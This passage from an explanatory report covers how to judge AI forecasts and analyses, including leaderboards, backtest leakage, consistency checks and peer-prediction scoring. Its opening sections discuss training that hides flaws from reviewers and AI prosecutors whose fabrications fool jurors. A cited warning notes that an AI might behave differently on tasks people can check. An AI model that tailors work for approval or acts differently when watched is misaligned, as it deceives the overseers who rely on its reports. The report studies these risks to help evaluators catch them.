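The reviewer notices very few of the remaining flaws in either case, so the errors are concentrated where Bowkis and colleagues expect. This concentration isn't harmful in itself. If training fixes the flaws, the accepted analyses become more reliable. If it hides more than a quarter of the 180, they become less reliable, because a quarter of the accepted analyses were already flawed. The reviewer can't tell which has happened, since they accept 980 analyses and reject 20 in both cases.

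The main question is therefore whether training mostly fixes flaws or hides them, and the evidence is mixed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's corrected experiment suggests that a model will learn to be right when it has the information it needs and its reward depends on being right. In Wei and colleagues' trials, the prosecutors' fabrications became more frequent, but also easier for an unchanged version of the same model to recognise. This suggests that training doesn't always make errors subtler, though the juror may have been so easy to fool that subtler fabrications earned no extra reward.

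Human researchers also work for the approval of reviewers, and their papers contain errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but think that training optimises an AI's work for approval more strongly. They also expect AIs to make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and to make the same mistakes as one another because they share training data and methods. Agreement among ten AI analyses would then be weaker evidence than it seems. These are mostly predictions about future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's AI errors are fairly easy to catch.

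In most sciences, later experiments expose the errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues think that safety research can't count on this, because the first sign of a mistake might be the release of a dangerous AI. They consider debate between AIs as a possible remedy, but doubt that current forms of debate can combine many uncertain and related pieces of evidence.

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers miss only on tasks whose answers they can learn in some other way. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that experts can judge but the reviewers can't, or research projects that finished after the AI's knowledge cutoff. For forecasts, a developer could compare reviewers' ratings with actual outcomes, once before training and again after it. If approval rises faster than accuracy, training has made the forecasts more convincing than their accuracy justifies.

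## Scoring predictions against outcomes

If an AI predicts whether the number of US colds will halve by 2040, the quality of its writing won't affect the outcome. The Brier score uses only the stated probability and the outcome, so a longer or more confident rationale can't improve the score. A reviewer's impressions can still affect the grade if the reviewer chooses which forecasts to score after seeing the results, or decides afterwards what an ambiguous question meant.

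Testers prevent this by fixing the questions and the rules for resolving them in advance. They collect all the forecasts before anyone knows the answers, score them with a proper scoring rule, and compare the results with those of people who faced similar conditions.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a public test of this kind. In its original design, a program released 1,000 questions every two weeks. It took some from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and used databases to create others, such as whether the number of protests in Niger would rise by at least 10%. AI teams had 24 hours to answer, too little time to do the work by hand. If a team skipped a database question, the program entered a forecast of 50%, so teams couldn't improve their scores by answering only easy questions.

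Superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions in July 2024 to provide a human baseline. The superforecasters clearly beat the best AI model, and leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did only about as well as the public's median forecast.

### AI and human forecasters in late 2026

By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave p = 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. These p-values mean that the tests didn't detect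 a difference in accuracy, though one may still exist.

Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters and many AI systems ("bots") answer the same new questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. It also picks a team of ten bots by their results on questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot can't join the team through luck on the shared questions. If the bot team gave the actual outcome a probability of b and the professionals gave it p, the bots' score on that question is 100 × ln(b/p). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average scores for six seasons.

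| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave a 70% probability to an event that happened, a forecaster who gave it 57% would score about −20, and one who gave it 69.8% would score about −0.26.

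The professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer, but this lead was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = .935). The p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either group could plausibly be better by as much as 6 points. If the lead stayed at 0.26, Metaculus would need more than 500 times as many questions to show that it was real.

These results are for the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten individual places, down from nine in the spring. Wilson analysed the spring results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

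Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and AIs. In the spring, according to Alexander, a bot from the company Preseen came third on about fifty questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but still calls these "more like exhibition results" than a strict test.

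### The dispute over ForecastBench

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the AIs keep improving while the human baseline is still from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though earlier research found that teams do better. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

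ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty because the AIs now answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered. On questions from prediction markets, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, reports that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August. Their average Brier score on these was 0.083, against 0.100 for the market, a lead of 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on its own questions. Its lead over the superforecasters was therefore about 0.005, which is too small to establish with 57 questions.

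Good Judgment also asks whether the AIs are just copying the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for these questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus calculates that submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. ForecastBench's own simple AI forecasters typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the price, they typically scored 68.1, which is still lower than the score for copying it exactly.

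After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. The allowance matters because, with enough entries, some will beat the market by luck. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* made the same point about the human baseline: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Dominus's comparison was slightly harsh on the entries, however, because it used a market price ten days newer than the one forecasters saw.

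Cassi's system and the superforecasters would each pass an ordinary test against the market (p = .004 and .017). Dominus considers this test fair because other people had named both before the reanalysis. This argument is good for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi's system, because the Forecasting Research Institute named it for being at the top of the leaderboard, and luck could have helped put it there.

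The Metaculus contest is better evidence of parity between people and bots than ForecastBench, because both groups answered the same questions in the same season. ForecastBench's results still help a reviewer see what an AI's accuracy depends on. No market gives a price for colds in 2040, and an AI that relies heavily on prices might do worse without one. People rely on prices too, as when one superforecaster wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

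### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose two forecasters answer the same n questions, and we subtract one forecaster's Brier score from the other's on each question. If these differences have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average is s/√n. By the usual convention, an average difference of d is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which requires

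n = (1.96 × s / d)²

If d is 0.02 and s is 0.2, this gives about 385 questions. But a test with 385 questions would miss a true difference of 0.02 about half the time, because luck will make the observed difference smaller than 0.02 that often. To have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% *power*), the testers should replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which gives about 785 questions.

| True difference in Brier score | Questions for 1.96 standard errors | Questions for 80% power |
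|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62 | 126 |
| 0.02 | 385 | 785 |
| 0.01 | 1,537 | 3,140 |
| 0.005 | 6,147 | 12,559 |

Detecting half the difference in scores requires four times as many questions. With fifty questions, as in a Metaculus Cup, and the same standard deviation, the difference would have to be about 0.055 to be significant.

The standard deviation depends on how much the forecasters disagree. If one says a, the other says b and the event has a true chance of t, the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 2|a − b|√(t(1 − t)). For forecasters who are 20 percentage points apart on a coin toss, this is 0.2. Comparing forecasters who mostly agree takes fewer questions. Dominus's confidence interval for the superforecasters implies a standard deviation of about 0.065 for the difference between their scores and the market's, which is why 57 questions were enough to suggest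 that they had beaten it.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, and many are not. In ForecastBench, forecasters make up to eight forecasts about the same database series, each for a different date. If m results have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are equivalent to only m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent results. Eight results with a correlation of .5 are therefore equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

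When questions are related, a forecaster can also win by gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting US politics in 2025 before knowing who would win the 2024 election. Suppose the election is a coin toss, and each of 100 later events has a 90% chance if the Republicans win and a 10% chance if the Democrats do. An honest forecaster says 50% for every event and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes a Republican win says 90% for every event and gets about 0.09 if the Republicans win and 0.73 if the Democrats do.

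The gambler's average is 0.41, much worse than the honest forecaster's, but the gambler wins the contest half the time. With many entrants, someone who guessed right will probably finish first. The winner of a 2022 contest admitted to structuring answers to "maximize my probability of winning". Paleka and colleagues don't know whether AI forecasters do this, but a developer who picks the top entry could select a lucky gambler either way. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the result.

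The Brier score is particularly poor at detecting errors in forecasts of rare events. If a kind of catastrophe has a 2% chance, a forecaster who says 0.2% has an expected Brier score only 0.0003 worse than one who says 2%. Showing that 2% was the better forecast would take roughly 1,900 independent questions for 80% power. A forecaster could give catastrophes a tenth of their true probability and still have an excellent overall score, because nearly all of the score would come from other questions.

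### How backtests leak the answers

Testers can get 785 resolved questions immediately by asking about past events. Paleka and colleagues describe how the answers can leak through search tools, the model's memory, and the choice of questions.

Suppose testers in 2025 ask an AI a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so an AI that knows the testers already have the answer can infer that it is no, even if it has never heard of her death. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% of those in another had answers that could be inferred this way. Testers can avoid this problem by using only questions for which either answer would be known by the time of the test.

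Some testers write their questions after the events, using news reports. But the news mostly covers things that happened, and a question based on a report may include details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Even simple classifiers could answer over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly, using patterns in their wording. This method can also miss questions that people would have asked beforehand. A company that closes in early 2025 gets little coverage later that year, so few testers would think to ask about its autumn revenue, though a forecaster in 2024 might well have been asked about it.

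Limiting a search to old pages doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the top results were about US politics, although the date became politically important only when rioters attacked the Capitol in 2021. One page had the wrong date. Another seemed to be correctly dated, but the search engine probably ranked it highly because of what happened later.

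Testers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events from before and after its knowledge cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, they suspect that it remembers the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026) found in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which the usual check would have treated as a sign of leakage.

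The likely reason is that a model knows more about the world just after its cutoff than a year later, so it can predict events in that earlier period better. Zhang and Stadie prove that testers can't distinguish this legitimate advantage from memorised answers using scores alone, however many questions they ask.

Even a slight memory of an outcome can improve a model's score a lot. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance if it had no memory of the outcome, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth reduces its Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w).

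Testers can measure leakage by looking for a sudden change in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, since ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. They can also compare the model with a similar one whose earlier cutoff rules out memorised answers. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found a sign of leakage in one leading model, but no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five others that had looked suspicious. Backtests can therefore still be useful, but a good score means little without such a comparison.

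### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also train a model on outcomes, so that its reward depends on what happened instead of on what a rater thought. Because the reward doesn't depend on the rationale, it gives the model no incentive to make a wrong forecast sound convincing, but also none to explain its real reasons.

The simplest method is to reward the model for each correct answer, but this doesn't discourage overconfidence. A model that thinks its answer has a 60% chance of being right will earn the same reward whether it says it is 60% or 100% confident. Sarfati and colleagues describe a method by Damani and colleagues that adds a reward based on the Brier score. For example, a developer could give the model 1 point if its answer is correct, then subtract (q − o)², where q is its stated confidence and o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

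If the answer's true chance of being correct is t, the expected reward is

t − t(1 − t) − (q − t)²

Suppose a model's score is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier term, the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If its answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the model averages 0.36 by stating 60% confidence and only 0.20 by stating 100%. Without the point for correctness, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the point included, a model that accurately states its chance t of being correct averages t², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that probability.

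According to Sarfati and colleagues, recent models trained on outcomes can rival or beat people on prediction markets and open-ended questions. But accuracy and calibration don't always improve together. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was still overconfident after training on tens of thousands of resolved questions. Probes of its internal activity gave much better calibrated estimates of whether its answers were right than its stated confidence did.

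Training on past events can also teach a model what happened instead of how to forecast. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who won an election and then has to predict who won the earlier primaries. Developers can avoid this by presenting the questions in date order, but then the model always knows what happened shortly before each event, so it practices forecasting a few weeks ahead rather than as far ahead as 2040.

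### Trusting a record beyond the questions behind it

Suppose the AI that gave the 7% cold forecast has an excellent record on questions that resolved within a few months. A reviewer still has to decide how much weight to give that record when judging a forecast for 2040.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone could check a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by finding out whether its authors are reputable and whether other physicists reviewed it. A reviewer who reads an AI's rationale for a prediction is evaluating the output, while one who looks at the AI's track record is evaluating the process. The track record is most useful when the reviewer can't judge the output well, but that is also when it is hardest to check whether the record is relevant.

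Carlsmith describes evaluating a process as asking how well performance on tasks we can check carries over to tasks we can't. For example, developers could train an AI on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones, to see whether it might cope with problems too hard for them to grade. A reviewer could do something similar with forecasts by checking how quickly an AI's advantage over the base rate shrinks as it predicts further ahead. In an invented case where its Brier score beats the base rate by 0.08 at one month, 0.04 at one year and 0.02 at three years, it probably won't beat the base rate by much at fourteen years. Carlsmith warns that this kind of evidence fails if an AI deliberately behaves differently on the tasks people can check.

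ForecastBench's original design included forecasts for up to ten years ahead. The ten-year forecasts from 2024 won't resolve until 2034, when nobody will be using the models that made them. A human forecaster can build up a record over decades, but developers replace AI models every few months, so a long-range record will always belong to an old model. To use that record to judge a newer model, a reviewer would have to assume that the newer model is at least as good at long-range forecasting, which is plausible but hard to check.

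A good record on one subject may also fail to carry over to another. The forecasters who underestimated AI progress year after year included people and AIs with excellent records on other subjects. The reviewer should therefore look for a record on medical or public health questions, although there may be too few such questions for a reliable comparison.

Conditional questions are another test of whether skill carries over. Around November 2025, according to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The AIs didn't seem to fully understand what conditional questions meant. Experts at the institute, who are working on a new test, expect gradual improvement. They still think AIs are worse at this than top superforecasters, but they wouldn't guess whether AIs are better than an average smart person.

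Such a test needs many more questions, because testers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. If that happens one time in ten, they need about 7,850 questions to get 785 scores. ForecastBench's original design avoided some of this waste by requiring a probability for every combination of two events. If an AI gives a 50% chance of a Democratic win and a 10% chance of a Democratic win followed by a market crash, its implied chance of a crash if the Democrats win is 20%. One of the four combinations always happens, so testers can score every set of answers.

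Even an AI with perfect conditional forecasts might not know what causes what. This is why the Forecasting Research Institute uses the replayable strategy game Freeciv. Suppose players mostly build walls around cities under threat. Walled cities might then fall 30% of the time and unwalled ones only 10%. An AI that predicted these figures would be right about the conditional question, but anyone who concluded from them that walls were harmful would be wrong.

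To find the effect of walls, researchers could load a game in which an enemy threatens a city, then play it 200 times with a wall and 200 times without. If the city fell 90 times without the wall and 60 times with it, the wall would have reduced the chance of defeat from 45% to 30%. The researchers could compare these figures with the AI's causal forecast. Replaying also reduces the role of luck, because researchers can compare a forecast of 30% with how often the city fell instead of with a single result.

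Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the real world, so a good score in Freeciv wouldn't prove that an AI can predict the effects of a policy. The researchers are more interested in how much worse an AI does on causal questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander sees no obvious reason why this gap would differ in the real world, but that is an assumption, and nobody can replay an election to check it. A large gap would be more informative than a small one, because an AI that can't separate cause from coincidence in a game with fixed rules probably can't do it in an economy.

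The reviewer at the foundation can get more relevant evidence by asking the AI about earlier steps towards halving colds. For instance, the AI could estimate the chance that a nasal spray will start a large trial by the end of 2028, or that the US will begin tracking colds more closely by then. These questions would resolve about twelve years before the original one, and their outcomes would depend partly on the same factors. A few results could expose a serious mistake in the AI's view of the project while the foundation still had time to change its plans, though they wouldn't establish the AI's accuracy.

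## Checks that do not wait for the outcome

Before the outcome is known, a reviewer can ask the AI several related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. Suppose the AI gives a 50% chance that a nasal spray against colds will enter a large trial by 2028, and a 60% chance that the spray will work if that trial takes place. In a separate conversation, it gives a 40% chance that the trial will take place and the spray will work. These answers are inconsistent, because the first two imply a 30% chance of both.

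The first two answers imply a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of both events, so the three answers can't all be right. They break the rule that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), although the AI hasn't committed the conjunction fallacy, since 40% is less than 50%. A *consistency check* tests whether related forecasts obey the laws of probability. A violation proves that at least one forecast is wrong before any of them resolves, but it doesn't show which one. The 40% would fit if the chance of a trial were about 67%, or if the chance of success given a trial were 80%.

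### A bet that wins whatever happens

Suppose the AI had to buy and sell tickets at prices set by its own probabilities. If it gave A a 50% chance, a ticket paying $100 if A happens would cost $50. A trader could sell the AI a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if the trial takes place and the spray works. The trader could then buy two tickets from the AI. The first costs $30 and pays $60 if the trial takes place. The second costs $60 and pays $100 if the spray works, and the AI refunds it if there is no trial.

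| Outcome | Ticket sold on both | Ticket on the trial | Ticket on success, given a trial | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, spray works | −$60 | +$30 | +$40 | $10 |
| Trial, spray fails | +$40 | +$30 | −$60 | $10 |
| No trial | +$40 | −$30 | $0 | $10 |

Economists and philosophers call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a trader can find a Dutch book against a finite set of probabilities if and only if no single probability distribution fits them all. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) bases a test of AI models on this theorem. If there is no Dutch book against a model's answers, no further check on those answers can find a contradiction. If there is one, the size of the guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the answers are.

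### The first tests on AI models

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted a way to find mistakes in models that are better than people at a task. Leela Chess Zero, for example, plays chess so well that nobody can say whether its rating of a position is right. But if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. The researchers found rare positions in which rotating or reflecting the board changed Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%.

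They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on forecasting questions. The table shows how often the models' answers strongly violated each check.

| Check | What it requires | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Paraphrase | Different wordings of a question get the same answer | 31% | 13% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts of the 100-metre world record never get slower in later years | 42% | 16% |
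| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 69% | 59% |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on every check except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that complex checks could keep exposing errors as models improve. The results for different checks aren't comparable, though, because the thresholds differed. A strong violation of negation meant that the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to more than 20 points above or below 100%, while a difference of just over 4 points between the two products that should be equal was enough to violate Bayes' rule.

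The researchers then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. Strong violations of negation fell from 11% to 3%, but violations of the paraphrase check rose from 13% to 17%. So fixing one kind of inconsistency doesn't necessarily fix the others.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* and compared consistency with accuracy. They collected questions from forecasting sites and generated others from news articles. GPT-4o combined these into related questions, such as "P and Q" or "Q, given P". Random pairs produce odd questions, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka grows more rice, so a model scored the pairs for relevance and the researchers kept the most relevant. Another step rejected sets of questions that didn't have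 the intended logical relationship. The forecaster answered every question separately.

The researchers measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee in a market whose prices move as the trader bets. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite q, the profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is about 0.010 for answers of 50% and 60%, and 0.057 for answers of 89% and 1%, although both totals miss 100% by ten points. The second pair is worse because a forecaster who says 89% should give the opposite outcome a probability of 11%, eleven times the stated 1%. The researchers counted 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks based on questions from forecasting sites.

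The next table gives correlations between forecasters' violations and their Brier scores. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | .92 | .71 |
| The same rule for three events | .78 | .75 |
| Negation | .60 | −.36 |
| Paraphrase | .57 | .13 |
| All ten checks combined | .62 | .49 |

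The rule that the nasal spray forecasts broke was among the best indicators of accuracy on both sets of questions. Negation, the simplest check, was an unreliable indicator. But the study compared only a few forecasters, built from eight models. Some of the correlation between following the rule and accuracy is also due to better models tending to be better at everything. Errors on a general knowledge exam also correlated with Brier scores, at .55 and .38.

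These correlations are across forecasters, so they could help a reviewer choose which AI to use, but they don't show that an AI's most consistent forecasts are its most accurate ones.

### Results on newer models

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models correctly handle mutually exclusive and nested events, and calls this ability "largely mature". Newer studies still find many violations of probability rules. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Each model saw 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and gave probabilities for 14 related events the next day, such as a return within a certain range. It gave each probability in a separate conversation.

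The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the amount staked against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 20% against Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models again tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of .91 between the two rankings, although all the Brier scores were between 0.197 and 0.216. Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes, which would affect their accuracy.

Irrelevant remarks, even a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent. Inconsistency rose most, by up to about tenfold, when the user mentioned feeling optimistic or having a gut feeling of 70%. It almost disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one message. A reviewer should therefore ask related questions in separate conversations, because an AI that sees them together can make its answers match without knowing any more about colds.

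The check works just as well on distant events. Andrews and Sarkar asked the same model about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, and found guaranteed profits of 0.7% to 0.8%.

Other recent models also pass simple checks more often than complex ones. In tests of five models, Cho and Koshiyama found that at most 10% of answers broke the conjunction rule. But in 27–47% of cases, the models' probabilities failed to rise steadily as the evidence for an event got stronger.

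### Consistent but wrong

Forecasts can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but perfectly consistent. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything passes several of their checks. (It would fail the nasal spray check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.)

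Correcting inconsistent forecasts doesn't necessarily make them accurate either. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of an AI that says a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second probability can't be higher than the first. The smallest correction makes both 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right.

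The researchers trained a small model to revise groups of related forecasts by GPT-5.1 after reading the reasoning behind each. They rewarded the model for accuracy on resolved questions and penalised it for inconsistency. The table compares this method with several alternatives on ForecastBench questions. The last column covers forecasts that should add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in inconsistency |
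|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Without the penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Without the written reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Smallest correction that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its own forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The penalty made the forecasts more consistent but had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = .70). The written reasoning mattered much more. The last two methods removed every contradiction, making one set of forecasts more accurate and the other less accurate. A reviewer running these checks would find nothing wrong with either set.

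A developer who trains an AI to pass consistency checks may therefore lose a useful warning sign without getting better forecasts. Paleka and colleagues saw something similar when they corrected GPT-4o mini's forecasts using its answers to related questions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the researchers had targeted, but not reliably on other checks, and accuracy didn't reliably improve. The researchers suggest having a second AI look for new checks that the first would fail.

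Training for accuracy may improve consistency more than training for consistency improves accuracy. Andrews cites an experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which training on the outcomes of forecasts reduced consistency violations, although the training hadn't targeted them.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Another way to score a forecast early is to compare it with other people's. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with strong records into two groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects that median to be accurate does best by working out the right answer.

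Reciprocal scoring can go wrong if people expect the others to be lazy. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these wins if all three choose it. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the others always does serious modelling, and everyone believes that serious modelling leads to the same number, the only sensible answer is 500 million. Reciprocal scoring depends on both assumptions.

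In a randomised experiment, forecasters with this incentive were about as accurate as forecasters whose scores depended on outcomes. Both groups were more accurate than a control group with no incentive for accuracy. The researchers could measure accuracy only on questions that resolved, so the result is weaker evidence about questions that never resolve.

Reciprocal scoring can also reward answers to causal questions. In a second study, superforecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths by comparing deaths under current policy with deaths if the government adopted each one immediately. This kept the effect of a policy separate from the circumstances that lead governments to adopt it. Karger and colleagues think the resulting ranking of policies holds up well in hindsight. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using the method for long-range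 questions about catastrophes.

A forecaster who knows something the others don't has a reason to leave it out of their forecast. Suppose one forecaster has read an important article in an uncommon language. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if none of them reads the language, they could easily all miss it.

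### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* introduced *peer prediction*, which rewards people for reports that help predict what someone else will report. Suppose two reviewers independently look for a serious flaw in a rationale. The organiser knows that 40% of rationales have one, that each reviewer notices 80% of real flaws, and that each mistakenly finds a flaw in 10% of sound rationales. The second reviewer then has a 69% chance of finding a flaw if the first found one, and a 19% chance if the first did not.

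The organiser uses the first reviewer's report to choose one of these two probabilities as a forecast of the second report, then gives the first reviewer that forecast's Brier score. A reviewer who has found a flaw averages 0.21 by reporting it and 0.46 by hiding it, if the second reviewer is honest.

But the organiser has to know all these probabilities, and the reviewers must share the same beliefs about them. Two lazy reviewers could also agree never to report a flaw. They would each score 0.04, better than the 0.18 that honest reviewers would average.

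In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, which doesn't require the organiser to know the probabilities. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. If 30% of reviewers call a rationale flawed but the average prediction was 20%, that answer earns ln(1.5), or 0.41. Calling it sound earns ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

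Reviewers do best by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A reviewer who finds a flaw expects more of the others to find one than a reviewer who finds none does, and therefore expects the group to underestimate how many reviewers will report a flaw. This works only if people start with the same beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule and belong to a large enough group.

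*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the method mainly by asking people what they recognised. Karger and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. But an honest answer can still be inaccurate. A reviewer who sincerely finds a false prediction obvious should say so under this scoring rule.

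A later version is meant to find the correct answer. In a 2017 paper listed on MIT's research page *Bayesian Truth Serum*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 65% of people say "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people predicted that 75% would. "No" is more popular than predicted, and it is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. The method can overrule a mistaken majority if a minority knows the answer and knows that most people don't.

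### Peers who share a mistake

Suppose the true chance that colds halve is 30%, but ten AI models trained on similar text all give answers between 5% and 9%, with a median of 7%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the median, each model's penalty is at most 0.0004, while a forecaster who says 30% gets 0.053. Scoring against outcomes would reverse this ranking, because over many similar questions the forecaster who says 30% would have a Brier score 0.053 better than one who says 7%. Searching for surprisingly popular answers wouldn't help either, because all ten models make the same mistake and there is no better-informed minority to find.

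If AI systems share errors as Bowkis and colleagues expect, someone who combines several AI analyses as if they were independent could be far too confident, even if each analysis is sound and states its own uncertainty correctly.

People share mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, although the evidence didn't support it. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded a physicist for predicting that other physicists held this belief. Choosing forecasters with strong records, as Karger and colleagues recommend, doesn't always prevent this. A forecaster who gave AI a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026, but expected other top forecasters to say 5%, would have done best under reciprocal scoring by saying 5%.

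Reviewers who all find the same rationale convincing would also score well under this method, because each can correctly predict that the others will accept the 7% forecast.

The reviewer at the foundation has two other forecasts close to the AI's 7%, and can use resolved questions to estimate how much evidence that agreement provides. If two forecasters' errors are equally large on average and uncorrelated, averaging their forecasts halves the expected squared error. If the errors have a correlation of .8, averaging reduces the expected squared error by only 10%. A less accurate forecaster who uses different evidence may therefore be more useful as a second opinion than another excellent AI that has read the same sources.

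## Changing the rater's task

An organisation that can't wait for the outcome can still change how its reviewers judge a forecast. For example, it could ask them to make their own forecasts first, check one claim at a time, or listen to two AIs argue.

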